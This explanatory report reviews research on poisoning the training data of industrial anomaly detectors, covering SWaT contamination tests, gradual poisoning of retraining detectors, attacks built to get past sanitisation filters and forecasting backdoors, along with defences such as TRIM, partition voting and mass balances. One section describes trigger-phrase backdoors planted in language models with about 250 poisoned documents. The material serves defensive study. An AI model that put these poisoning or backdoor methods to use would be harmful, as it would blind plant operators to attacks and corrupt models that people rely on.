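Feature noise hardly changed any detector's score, but the noise was weak, with a standard deviation 0.15 times that of the column. If the tank's level varies with a standard deviation of 100 mm, the typical error is 15 mm. This noise raises a column's variance by about 2% in the altered rows, and by about 0.2% over the whole archive when one row in ten is altered.

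The errors were also independent. One row's level might be 15 mm too high and the next row's 10 mm too low, while the flow errors varied separately, so over many rows the errors largely cancelled out. An attacker could lower every level reading by 15 mm whenever the pump runs, or adjust level and flow together so that a false relationship looks normal. Ozbek and colleagues tested neither kind of change, and say their result does not establish robustness to biased, coordinated or persistent corruption.

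The result suggests that modest random noise in a tenth of the normal rows harms these detectors much less than attack rows labeled as normal do. A plant with limited time to clean its archive could reasonably check the event log before trying to remove sensor noise.

### What the random split does to the scores

The random split can put adjacent seconds in different sets, a problem that *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) calls adjacency leakage. In a contamination experiment, this leakage can distort the scores both before and after contamination.

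Before contamination, a normal test row often has a near-copy in the training data from one second earlier or later. A neighbour method therefore gives it a very low anomaly score, which makes attacks easier to distinguish and raises the clean score. After contamination, an attack row in the test may also have a near-copy in the training data. At 1% injection, the nearest injected row from the same attack is typically about ten seconds away. Both effects increase the measured loss.

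The time-ordered protocol for LSTM-AE avoids the first problem but not the second. Its test attacks come from the second half of the attack-day file, and its contaminating rows come from a random 70% of the attack rows in the other detectors' data, so some attack rows could be in both its training and its test data. *AdaTrendLike* (2026) deals with this kind of overlap by reporting results both with and without the injected anomalies in the test set.

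The experiment is therefore most relevant to a plant that faces the same attack again after labelling the first occurrence as normal. Its estimate is less reliable for a new attack. A better test would contaminate the training data with some attacks and test on others, without dividing the rows of any one attack between the two sets. Weak splits are a wider problem in the field. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, examined 18 reviews and comparative studies and found disciplined separation of training and test data in fewer than half.

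The clean baseline may also have been contaminated. Ozbek and colleagues describe their main data as 449,919 rows pooled from the normal and attack files, including 54,621 attack rows. *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) gives the same two numbers for the attack file alone. The ten row-by-row detectors therefore probably learned "normal" behaviour from the gaps between attacks, including the hours when the plant was still recovering. If so, the experiment measured the effect of adding more disturbed rows to a baseline that already contained some.

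### How far the ranking carries over

All the results come from one plant with an unusual set of attacks. The 598-minute event accounts for about two thirds of the attack rows, and *PATH* (2024) reports that inspecting a single column can detect 65% of SWaT's anomalous time steps. A row-by-row detector that missed only the long event would have a recall of about 0.34 and an F1 of at most 0.51. LOF, ABOD and KNN all fell below that F1 at 1% injection, so they must also have missed other attacks or raised false alarms. Still, the long event could account for much of the drop, and the pattern might differ at a plant with shorter attacks.

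Unequal tuning also affects the comparison. The researchers tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of LSTM-AE, and chose the final versions partly by how well they withstood similarity-targeted injection. They also tuned PCA and the one-class SVM, but left the other detectors at or near their default settings. KNN's default of five neighbours makes it easy to contaminate. With 50 neighbours it might have withstood the smallest injection, though perhaps with a lower clean score.

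These differences make the exact ranking of the detectors less useful to a plant owner. They probably do not explain the whole gap between PCA's worst loss of 0.045 and ABOD's of 0.674, since clean scores for most detectors varied by less than 0.01 between seeds. None of the attacks searched for the most harmful rows, as optimised poisoning of retrained detectors does, so losses could be larger than any measured here.

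### When the test set has the same wrong labels

Ozbek and colleagues kept their validation and test labels correct to measure the damage from mislabelled training data. A plant that takes its training, validation and test sets from the same mislabelled archive may not detect that damage.

Suppose a test set contains 100 attack rows, 40 of which are labeled "normal", and the training data contains the same error. Detector A has learned to accept those 40 rows and flags only the other 60. Its measured recall is 100% because only those 60 rows are labeled as attacks, but its true recall is 60%. Detector B flags all 100 attack rows. Neither detector flags any rows that are actually normal.

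| Detector | Rows flagged | Reported precision | Reported recall | Reported F1 | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B | 100 | 60% | 100% | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The test counts B's 40 extra detections as false alarms, so anyone choosing by F1 would install the worse detector. If the validation set contains the same error, an engineer who raises the threshold until the supposed false alarms stop may suppress alerts for attacks that the detector had scored correctly.

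A larger test set from the same archive does not help if the same share of attacks is mislabelled. Engineers need some test events whose timing they know independently. They could, for example, briefly hold a level reading constant under supervision and note the time on a separate clock. For past attacks, they can plot the affected readings around each labelled start and end, as Pordelkhaki and colleagues did.

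Training data can also be cleaned automatically. *IMPACT* estimates how strongly each training sample influences the model and relabels suspected contamination as anomalous. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* compares several techniques on four public machine-health data sets and reports that they can improve detection. But a plant still needs correctly labelled test events to check whether the cleaning has worked. With the labels in the example above, a technique that turned detector A into detector B would appear to have made the detector worse.

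## Poisoning a detector that keeps retraining

The detectors that Ozbek and colleagues contaminated learned once from a fixed archive. But many plant detectors retrain regularly on recent readings, which gives an attacker repeated chances to change what the detectors treat as normal. Between 2020 and 2022, Moshe Kravchik of Ben-Gurion University and his co-authors published three papers on whether an attacker could do this by falsifying a single sensor. The first concluded that such detectors were robust, but the other two reported that most attempts succeeded.

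### Why plants retrain

Equipment wears, sensors age and engineers change settings, so a detector's model of normal behaviour goes out of date. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) reports that readings from SWaT's chemical analysers drifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal week and the attack days, and attributes this to used-up reagents and dirty probes. That drift and a scaling fault together limited a detector's precision to 0.16.

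Resetting the alarm threshold is easier than retraining, but it may not be enough. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, researchers trained a model on SWaT data from 2015 and reset its threshold using data from 2017. This worked poorly, probably because the plant's configuration had changed, and the paper concludes that retraining is more reliable.

Ordinary drift and deliberate falsification can produce identical data. *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (2025) simulates water networks in which some sensors start to read 2% low partway through the run and stay that way. The paper treats this as drift, to which a detector should adapt, but an attacker who lowered the same readings by 2% would produce the same data.

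### How small steps move the limit

Suppose the pump on the example tank runs on a timer, and the level is always 500 mm when the pump starts. A simple detector stores the average of these starting levels and raises an alarm if a new reading differs from the average by more than 20 mm. Each week it retrains on the past week's readings, leaving out any that raised an alarm.

An attacker who wants the detector to accept 400 mm cannot report that value right away. But if the attacker reports 480 mm for the first week, no alarm sounds and the stored average becomes 480. Lowering the reported value by another 20 mm each week brings the average down to 420 after four weeks, and in the fifth week the detector accepts 400.

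Mixing in old data at each retraining slows the poisoning. The same shift takes eight weeks if the old average counts for half, and 40 weeks if it counts for nine tenths. But it also makes the detector adapt more slowly to real changes in the plant.

Reusing old data helps a detector only if the data is clean. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) discusses network detectors that store past examples and reuse them at every update, so a corrupted example does harm each time. According to research cited in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026), backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a model) can survive later training and even grow stronger.

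Real detectors are harder to shift than this one because they compare several signals at once. A false level reading also has to fit the flows and pump states recorded with it.

### Three papers and two conclusions

The detectors in all three papers are small autoencoders that retrain only on data that has raised no alarm. In the main experiments, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. The attacker falsifies one sensor's reading before it reaches the controller, so the controller and the detector receive the same false value.

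The researchers created the false data in two ways. Interpolation mixes the normal pattern with the pattern of the planned attack, and increases the attack's share as the detector stops flagging the mixture. The gradient method calculates how changes to the false readings would alter the retrained network, then adjusts the readings to reduce the network's error on the planned attack. With both methods, each poisoning sample is a falsified stretch of readings, not a single row.

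*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested poisoning on ten recorded SWaT attacks that falsify a sensor. It excluded five others because the signals involved had shifted between the normal week and the attack days. Neither poisoning method could hide any of the ten attacks at full size. With smaller false changes, four attacks went undetected. The detector missed one of these even without poisoning, but halving the alarm threshold exposed it. Adding two related signals to the detector stopped the other three.

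Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, recreated seven of these attacks, all on tank levels, by altering normal data. They tested each against detectors that read 2, 10, 20 or 30 time steps at once, for 28 settings in total. Interpolation succeeded in 25 settings and the gradient method in 20. Interpolation's three failures were all on attack 16, a slow fall in a level reading.

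*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) repeated these results and added BATADAL, WaDi and a simulated chemical plant.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) | Kravchik and colleagues (2021) | Kravchik and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Full | Full | Full, with separate tests of partial knowledge |
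| Sensors falsified per attack | One | One | One |
| New plant data | Ten recorded SWaT attacks | Seven SWaT attacks recreated on normal data | BATADAL, WaDi and a simulated chemical plant |
| Signals the detector reads | Two, or four in some retests | Three or four | Three or four |
| Samples in successful cases | 0 to 2 | 1 to 39 | 1 to 135 on the water data, 4 to 11 in the simulator |
| Successes | None of 10 at full size, 4 of 10 at reduced size | 45 of 56 tests | 14 of 16 tests on the water data, 4 of 4 simulated attacks |

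The attacks might be slower than they look from the sample counts. In tests on artificial waves, the original training set was only ten samples long, and many attacks needed several times that number. Kravchik and his co-authors say that an operator might discover an attack this long, and that normal changes in the plant could undo its effect.

### Why the results changed

Neither later paper cites the first, so the likely reasons have to come from comparing the experiments. One is the size of the false readings. In the recorded version of attack 32, the level reading reached 1.814 on a scale where 1.0 was the highest value in training. In two other attacks, a flow reading fell outside its normal range by more than 20 times the width of that range. The recreated attacks never moved a reading by more than the width of its normal range.

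The recreated attacks also left out some complications of the recorded ones. In a recorded attack, the other signals include the plant's response to the false reading and any drift since the normal week. The researchers altered only the level column in normal data, leaving the flows and pump states unchanged. They did this because they did not know the true levels during the recorded attacks and could not reconstruct them accurately.

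The retraining also differed. Kravchik and Shabtai added the false samples to the existing training set, and in their tests on artificial waves, the number of false samples needed grew almost in proportion to the size of that set. The 2021 experiments continued training the existing model on the false samples and only the latest part of the old data. As in the tank example, the model shifts faster when there is less old data.

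Adding related signals, as the first paper recommends, seems to protect the detector less than it first appeared to. With the same four signals, poisoning failed for attacks 33 and 36 in the 2020 tests but succeeded at every window length in 2021. None of the three papers reports an attempt to poison a detector that read all 51 SWaT signals.

The first paper's result therefore applies mainly to readings far outside the normal range, which a plant could often reject with a fixed limit. The later results matter more to a plant owner because their false readings are more plausible, but the method of recreating those readings probably made the attacker's task easier.

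### When the plant reacts

The 2022 experiments used a simulated chemical plant whose 20 controllers react to false readings as they would to real ones, a response missing from the altered recordings. The simulator, the Tennessee Eastman process, is a standard test case with 41 measurements. Kravchik and colleagues devised four attacks that each force a safety shutdown by falsifying one flow reading for about two or three hours.

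Before poisoning, the four attacks set off 276, 349, 73 and 133 alerts. Afterward, three set off none. The other set off 71, but only shortly before the shutdown, too late to be a useful warning.

This success took a lot of preparation. The controllers' reactions to the poisoning samples disturbed other signals and set off alarms, so the researchers had to train one model to predict those reactions and another to predict shutdowns. For the second model, they used between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases per attack. Whether a given attack shut the plant down depended on its timing, and the poisoning could cause a shutdown too early. The gradient method was too erratic to use here.

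An attacker could not rehearse thousands of times on a real plant without being noticed, so they would need an accurate simulator. Kravchik and colleagues defend their assumption that the attacker has full knowledge by noting that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems, but knowing how the detector works is easier than predicting how the whole plant will behave.

### What happens when the attacker knows less

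The 2022 paper also used artificial waves to test whether false data designed for one detector works on another. It often did when the detectors differed only in their training algorithm. The text gives success rates of 40% for one alternative algorithm and 28% for another, based on 32 original successes. However, the accompanying table shows only 16 original successes, of which 13 carried over to the first algorithm and 9 to the second, so the rates appear to be 81% and 56%.

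False samples designed to poison a detector with a short window usually worked on one with a longer window, but rarely the other way round. These tests added all the false samples at once, without first checking whether the target detector would flag them, so they probably overstate the danger.

All 70 attempts failed when the target was a convolutional network instead of the autoencoder. The poisoning reduced the network's error on the planned attack about as much as it reduced the autoencoder's, but not enough to prevent an alarm. Keeping the detector's design secret could therefore help a plant, though an insider might know it.

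None of the three papers reports anyone deliberately poisoning an operating plant's training data. Their evidence for gradual poisoning through retraining comes entirely from recordings, artificial signals and simulation. The 2022 paper mentions Stuxnet, the malware that targeted nuclear centrifuges in Iran, as an example of a stealthy attack on machinery, but Stuxnet did not corrupt what a model learns.

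### Defences and what they cost

Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences in 2021, and the 2022 paper repeats the results. The first was to lower the alarm threshold. At the original threshold of 0.2, one or two samples were enough to hide attacks 3 and 16 at every window length. At 0.1, attack 16 succeeded only against the detector with a two-step window. The researchers could lower it to 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms.

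The second defence is a longer window. Interpolation needed one sample to hide attack 36 from a detector with a two-step window, but 32 samples with a 30-step window. The average F1 across all SWaT attacks fell only slightly, from 0.846 for single time steps to 0.824 for 40-step windows.

The third defense is to run two detectors with different window lengths and raise an alarm if either one does. On artificial waves, hiding a medium-sized attack took 8 samples against the short-window detector alone, 5 against the long-window one alone and 62 against both. This delays the attack but does not stop it, and the researchers did not test it on plant data. The long-window detector was easier to poison in this test, so a longer window does not always help.

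A detector that is harder to poison can also be worse at adapting to real change. Suppose the detector on the example tank halves its margin from 20 mm to 10 mm. The attacker then needs nine weeks instead of four to train it to accept a reading of 400. But if a technician fits a new transmitter that reads 15 mm higher, the detector raises an alarm at every pump start. Retraining never corrects this, because the detector leaves readings that trigger alarms out of its training data. An engineer has to check that nobody has falsified the new readings and then approve them by hand.

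The SWaT test of false alarms is probably weak evidence about this problem, because it used a detection method from earlier work, and in part of that work Kravchik and Shabtai had dropped the columns that drifted most. A better test would run the detector for months through known repairs and recalibrations, count the false alarms, and measure how long the detector took to adapt.

Later research on the question has been mostly theoretical. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proposes a check between rounds of training and proves that the model still converges if the number of poisoned rounds grows more slowly than the total. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who shifts the data slightly in every round. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) offers guarantees against an attacker who watches the model and adapts, as long as the false data comes from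 a set defined in advance. A plant could define part of that set with physical limits, such as the height of a tank.

Ozbek and colleagues note that, in industrial systems, corruption of training data has received much less direct study than attacks on finished detectors. *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, published in 2025, reports a similar gap in research on household and city systems.

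### A relation that does not move

The last layer of the autoencoders in the 2021 and 2022 papers could only produce values between −1 and 1, and retraining could not change this limit. Normal data lay between −0.5 and 0.5, which left room for ordinary drift, but even an attacker with unlimited time could not teach the detector to reproduce readings far outside the output range.

A mass balance is a more precise limit of this kind. Suppose an attack on the example tank makes the level reading rise by 1 mm per second while the real level stays still, as in SWaT attack 3. The recorded volume then rises by 60 litres per minute more than the recorded flows would produce. Retraining does not change this residual, even if the detector has learned to accept the attack completely. With a tolerance of 15 litres per one-minute row, the check would also catch the poisoning samples once they exceeded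 a quarter of the attack's full size.

Theory also supports using information from outside the training data. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves that if an attacker can alter unprotected data freely, the poisoned record of one system can be identical to the genuine record of another, so no test on that record alone can guarantee detection. A guarantee requires an extra assumption, and the paper gives the example of a sufficiently long period known to be free of attacks. An independent measurement of a tank's floor area could also help by ruling out some of the other systems that might have produced the record.

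The balance is much worse at detecting a slow offset. Lowering the level reading by 20 mm over a week adds only 0.002 litres to the average one-minute residual. A running total would eventually show the missing water, but a small flow meter error would produce a much larger discrepancy over the same period. A technician who measured the depth by hand once a month would find the reading about 80 mm too low.

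If an engineer resets the tolerance each month from recent residuals, an attacker can widen it step by step, as with a detector's threshold. The attacker may also be able to falsify the flow readings. Kravchik and colleagues warn that duplicate sensors offer little protection against a targeted attack because they usually share the same location and security. A level sensor and the flow meters beside it may share these too. An attacker who raised the recorded inflow by 60 litres per minute could then make the false rise in level pass the balance check.

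## What poisoning experiments outside industry found

Researchers have poisoned the training data of internet traffic monitors, medical dosing models, spam filters and language models. How much bad data an attacker needs depends heavily on the model. Outlier filters stop careless attacks but not attacks designed to get past them. Some defences come with guarantees, but these depend on assumptions that sensor data often doesn't meet.

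### Hiding an attack from a traffic monitor

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which a data set varies most. In Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites, four directions captured most of the normal variation in traffic across 54 links. A PCA-based detector raises an alarm when too much of a measurement lies outside those four directions.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested whether an attacker who controlled one site could hide a later flood of traffic from a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA). For a week before the flood, the attacker adds junk traffic to the route that the flood will take. Traffic on that route then varies more than usual, which shifts the main directions found by PCA towards the route and makes the flood resemble normal variation.

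The timing of the junk traffic matters as much as its volume. If the route carries 80, 100 and 120 units in three successive intervals, adding 20 units to the busiest interval raises the average by only 7% but multiplies the variance by 2.3. When the attacker added junk at times when traffic was already heavy, an average of 10% more traffic on the route's links raised the share of missed floods from 4% to 24%. Adding junk at random times had less effect. When the attacker increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

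The researchers called this slow version "Boiling Frog", after the folk tale of a frog that does not notice its water heating up. The title of Kravchik and Shabtai's *Can't Boil This Frog* probably alludes to it. A year later, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) analysed the attacks in more detail and proposed a defence. The paper's traffic detector retrained weekly and excluded any data that had raised an alarm, much like Kravchik and Shabtai's plant detectors.

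The 2009 paper's defence replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values cannot move far. For the readings 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the median is 100 and the median distance from it is 1. If an attacker changes the last reading to 202, the variance rises from 2 to 1,682, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. The defence also uses a new alarm threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on the resulting detector, and that without poisoning it performed about as well as ordinary PCA.

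Ordinary PCA failed in these experiments, yet the PCA detector that Ozbek and colleagues trained on mislabelled SWaT attacks in 2026 lost very little accuracy. The choice of bad data probably explains much of the difference. If a share p of a column's values shifts by d, the column's variance grows by p(1 − p)d². Suppose the example tank's level averages 650 mm with a standard deviation of 100 mm. If 1% of the rows read 1,000 mm, the variance grows by about 12%. If 10% do, the variance roughly doubles. But most SWaT attacks falsify a single sensor or actuator, and one column has limited influence on the directions that PCA computes from dozens of columns.

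The Abilene attacker, by contrast, added extra variance for a week, concentrating it on the route of the planned flood. The traffic detector also calculated its alarm threshold from the poisoned data, whereas Ozbek and colleagues reset their threshold using correctly labelled rows.

### Fitting a model while discarding suspicious records

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues poisoned linear regression models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The models predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates, and house prices. The researchers took 1,400 records from each data set and poisoned between 4 and 20% of the training data.

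In the worst case, the mean squared error was 156 times that of the unpoisoned model. When 8% of the training records were poisoned, the predicted warfarin dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. Older statistical methods for handling outliers gave little protection because the poisoned records resembled genuine ones. One of them, Huber regression, reduces the influence of records with large errors, but in one test its error was more than three times that of the undefended model.

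The researchers' own defence, TRIM, repeatedly fits a model and discards the records that fit it worst:

1. Choose n records at random, where n is the number believed to be genuine, and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the model's error on every record, including those left out, and keep the n records with the smallest errors.
3. Refit the model to those n records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model's error stops changing.

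Suppose an engineer wants to learn how far the example tank's level rises for each litre of net inflow. In four genuine records, 10, 20, 30 and 40 litres raise the level by 10, 20, 30 and 40 mm. In a fifth, poisoned record, 40 litres produce no rise. TRIM happens to leave out the 10-litre record first and fits a line through zero to the other four, which gives a slope of 0.64 mm per litre. The errors on all four genuine records are between 4 and 14 mm, and the error on the poisoned one is 26 mm. TRIM then drops the poisoned record, brings back the 10-litre one and refits the line, which gives the correct slope of 1 mm per litre.

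In every test on two common types of regression, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. It took 0.02 seconds on the house price data.

But TRIM requires the number of poisoned records as an input. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested it with estimates from 0 to 10% and found that a wrong estimate in either direction raises the test error. If the estimate is too low, some poison stays in, and if it is too high, TRIM discards genuine data. In the tank example, an engineer who assumed no poison would keep all five records and get a slope of 0.65.

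A plant owner rarely knows the right number of rows to discard. Genuine but unusual records also have large errors, so TRIM could discard, for example, the rows recorded while SWaT's operators were draining the raw-water tank. Losing those rows would harm a model that must later recognise draining.

### Poison designed to pass the filter

Many filters remove unusual records before training. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past five such filters. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the training data, and each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class. They counted an attack as successful only if it did significant damage against every filter.

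Adding about 124 poisoned emails to 4,137 clean ones from the Enron data set of genuine and spam emails raised the classifier's error from 3% to 24%. On film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. Existing attacks that weren't designed to get past filters were all stopped by them, so a defender who had tested only those attacks would have had false confidence in the filters.

| What the filter removes | How the poison gets past it |
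|---|---|
| Records far from the average of their class | The attacker keeps each record within the allowed distance. |
| Records far from the class average, measured along the line between the two averages | The attacker keeps each record within the allowed distance. |
| Records that a model trained on all the data fits badly | A tight cluster gives the model more reason to fit it. |
| Records outside the main directions of variation | A cluster pulls the main directions towards itself. |
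| Records far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Members of a cluster are one another's neighbours. |

Koh and colleagues trace the fourth filter to the 2009 work on PCA. The fifth uses the same distance as the KNN detector in the SWaT experiment and has the same weakness. Koh and colleagues also proved that, for common linear classifiers, an attacker can concentrate the poison at two points, one per class, without weakening the attack. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could add a little random noise to make the copies differ.

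In one of the three attacks, the attacker chooses a bad model that still fits the clean training data fairly well, then searches for records that would make training produce it. Because the bad model fits these records well, a filter that removes records with large errors may keep them. TRIM also selects records by their errors, so a similar attack might work against it. But the filter in this experiment, unlike TRIM, discarded records only once and did not refit repeatedly. On the Enron data, this attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds, whereas another took almost five hours.

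The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Few outsiders would know as much about a plant, although an insider might. The models were linear classifiers, which are simpler than many plant detectors.

All five filters learn what is normal from data that already contains the poison. Physical checks avoid this weakness, but an attacker can still design false data to stay within their limits. Koh and colleagues' attacks met a limit of this kind, since the word counts in a poisoned email had to be whole numbers of zero or more.

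### Why 250 documents are not 250 rows

The percentage of training data that is poisoned may be a misleading measure for very large models. To test this, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and larger models received proportionally more training text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

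They then measured how improbable each model's output became when a prompt contained the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned an existing language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a smaller data set. The poisoned examples trained the model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success.

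Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoors. In a separate test, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

Even for language models, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs is not always fixed. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack whose success depended on the percentage of training examples that were poisoned. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 among 10,000.

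There are at least two reasons not to apply the figure of 250 documents to sensor models. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), or 420,000 in total, whereas a SWaT row has only 51 readings. The trigger is also a phrase that ordinary text is unlikely to contain, so adding clean text does little to weaken what the model has learned about it. A false tank level usually lies among genuine readings from similar conditions, and more genuine readings can outweigh it.

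The number of false rows an attacker needs also depends on the type of model. The KNN detector in the SWaT experiment can accept an attack once its training data contains five similar rows, whatever the size of the archive. Archive size does matter for a detector based on an average. If the true level averages 650 mm, 250 false rows at 1,000 mm move the average by 8.5 mm in an archive of 10,000 genuine rows but by less than 0.1 mm in an archive of a million. To find the number for a particular plant, engineers would have to poison copies of that plant's training data and retrain its detector on them.

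### Backdoors in forecasts

Poisoning experiments on forecasting models are closer to the plant case because they use data more like a plant's. The attacker adds two patterns to the training record, a trigger in the readings the model forecasts from and a target made of the false values that follow. The trained model forecasts normally until the attacker inserts the trigger into live readings. On the example tank, the trigger could be a 3 mm ripple in the level, and the target could be a steady level for the next ten minutes. The model would then forecast no change while the tank is filling.

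*Mind the Intention* (2026) describes BackTime as the first attack of this kind and extends the idea to forecasts used to run electricity distribution networks. Other researchers have tried to control forecasts further ahead. *BadTime* (2025) reports that its own method can control forecasts 720 steps ahead, compared with 12 steps for BackTime and one other attack. With hourly readings, 720 steps is 30 days and 12 steps is half a day.

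In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), the target, which is the false part of the forecast, can start some time after the trigger, which would make it harder for an operator to connect the two. The paper's attacker can change the whole training set but does not know the model's design. Someone with access to an exported file on a contractor's laptop could be in the same position.

*TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a training method to defend forecasters, objects that BadTime assumes the attacker controls every input variable, although the variables usually come from many separate sources. The objection is weaker for a plant's training data, because one historian may hold every column and an intruder with an administrator's password could alter them all. Supplying the trigger in live data would be harder, because the attacker would have to falsify many instruments at once or intercept their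 readings where they come together.

An attacker who controlled every column could also pass a mass-balance check more easily. A 3 mm ripple in the tank's level leaves a residual of 3 litres, well within a tolerance of 15 litres per one-minute row. But if the pump adds 60 litres per minute and 30 flow out, a steady level reading leaves 30 litres unexplained every minute. The check would therefore miss the trigger but catch the target in the training data, unless the attacker had changed the flow readings to match.

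### What a guarantee covers

TRIM comes with a mathematical guarantee that makes no assumption about how the attacker designs the poison. Suppose there are n genuine records and p poisoned ones, and let α = p/n. TRIM looks for the n records and the model that together give the smallest total error. The n genuine records are one possible choice, so the smallest total cannot exceed the total error of a model trained only on them. At least n − p of the chosen records must be genuine. For ordinary regression, this gives

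average error on those genuine records ≤ (average error of the clean model) / (1 − α)

If there is one poisoned record for every five genuine ones, α is 0.2 and the error can grow by at most 25%. The proof applies to the best possible solution, but the repeated fitting can stop at a worse one. The guarantee also sets no limit on the error for up to p of the genuine records. With 100,000 genuine rows and 10,000 poisoned ones, the model could be badly wrong on 10,000 genuine rows. A ten-minute overflow recorded at one row per second fills only 600 rows, so the guarantee does not rule out a model that fails on overflows.

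Partition-and-vote training guarantees each prediction against a certain number of poisoned records. A fixed rule divides the training records into non-overlapping parts, a separate model learns from each part, and the models vote. A poisoned record can affect only the model trained on its part. If 40 of 50 models vote "attack" and 10 vote "normal", 14 poisoned records can change at most 14 votes, which leaves "attack" ahead by 26 to 24. For forecasts, the median can replace the vote. It stays within the range of the unpoisoned models' forecasts as long as poison reaches fewer than half of the models.

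The guarantee is only that the poison cannot change the answer, which may have been wrong anyway. Withstanding 250 poisoned records would also require at least 501 models, each trained on a small fraction of the data, even if their vote were unanimous.

The method protects time series less well because an attacker rarely falsifies only one row. A ten-minute attack covers 600 rows, and a random division of the data into 50 parts would put about 12 of them in each, so every model would train on false data. Sliding windows can also spread false data. If each training example contains 30 consecutive rows and overlapping windows go to different parts, one false row could reach 30 models, while a vote of 50 can withstand at most 24 changed votes. Shared data preparation can affect every model too. If a script rescales each column using the minimum and maximum of the whole archive, one extreme false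 reading changes the inputs to all 50 models.

Dividing the data by day keeps a short attack within one part, or two if it crosses midnight. SWaT's seven normal days would give seven models, and a unanimous vote could withstand three poisoned days. But each model would train on only one day, so it could flag an ordinary change on another day as an attack. Slow poisoning, or a sensor falsified throughout the week, would still affect every part. Giving each model different sensors would limit a falsified sensor to one model, but a model trained on the tank's level without its flows cannot learn how they are related.

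## Testing plant measurements against mass balances

The example tank has one balance, which relates a level to two flows, but a real plant has many balances that share meters, so a reading can fit one balance and violate another. Since the 1960s the process industry has tested balances together using data reconciliation, which adjusts the readings as little as possible to satisfy every balance. An unusually large adjustment suggests a problem with a meter.

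### A method built for faulty meters

Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* traces data reconciliation to a 1961 paper by Kuehn and Davidson. The oil company Amoco had the earliest published installation, and Exxon later wrote software for use across its plants. Engineers wanted consistent figures for control and accounting from meters whose readings never quite matched. They also wanted to find gross errors, which are much larger than ordinary noise. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, attribute these errors to miscalibrated or malfunctioning instruments and unsuspected leaks.

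Mass-balance tests do not account for attackers. The statistics assume that noise averages zero and that gross errors arise without regard to the balances, but someone who falsifies several meters together can choose errors that cancel out in the balances.

### The global test

Suppose stream 1 splits into streams 2 and 3, and stream 3 passes through a heat exchanger and comes out as stream 4. Each stream has a flow meter whose error has a standard deviation of 1 litre per minute. The meters on streams 1 to 4 read 100, 60, 45 and 40 litres per minute, respectively.

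| | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Stream 3 | Stream 4 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 100 | 60 | 45 | 40 | |
| Balance at the split | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −5 |
| Balance at the exchanger | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 5 |

The four readings form a vector, y. The coefficients in the lower two rows form the balance matrix A (which no longer denotes floor area), with 1 for a stream that flows in, −1 for one that flows out and 0 for one that is not involved. Multiplying A by y gives the residuals, r = Ay. The error covariance matrix V contains the variance of each meter's error and any covariance between the errors of two meters. Here every variance is 1 and the errors are independent.

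The global test combines the residuals into one number:

r′(AVA′)⁻¹r

The prime means that rows and columns swap places. AVA′ is the covariance that meter noise alone would give the residuals, so the formula measures how improbable they are. For this network it works out as

(2r₁² + 2r₁r₂ + 3r₂²) / 5 = (50 − 50 + 75) / 5 = 15

If the noise follows a normal distribution and no meter is faulty, the statistic has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per independent balance. With two balances, 95% of fault-free rows score below 5.99. A score of 15 therefore suggests a gross error.

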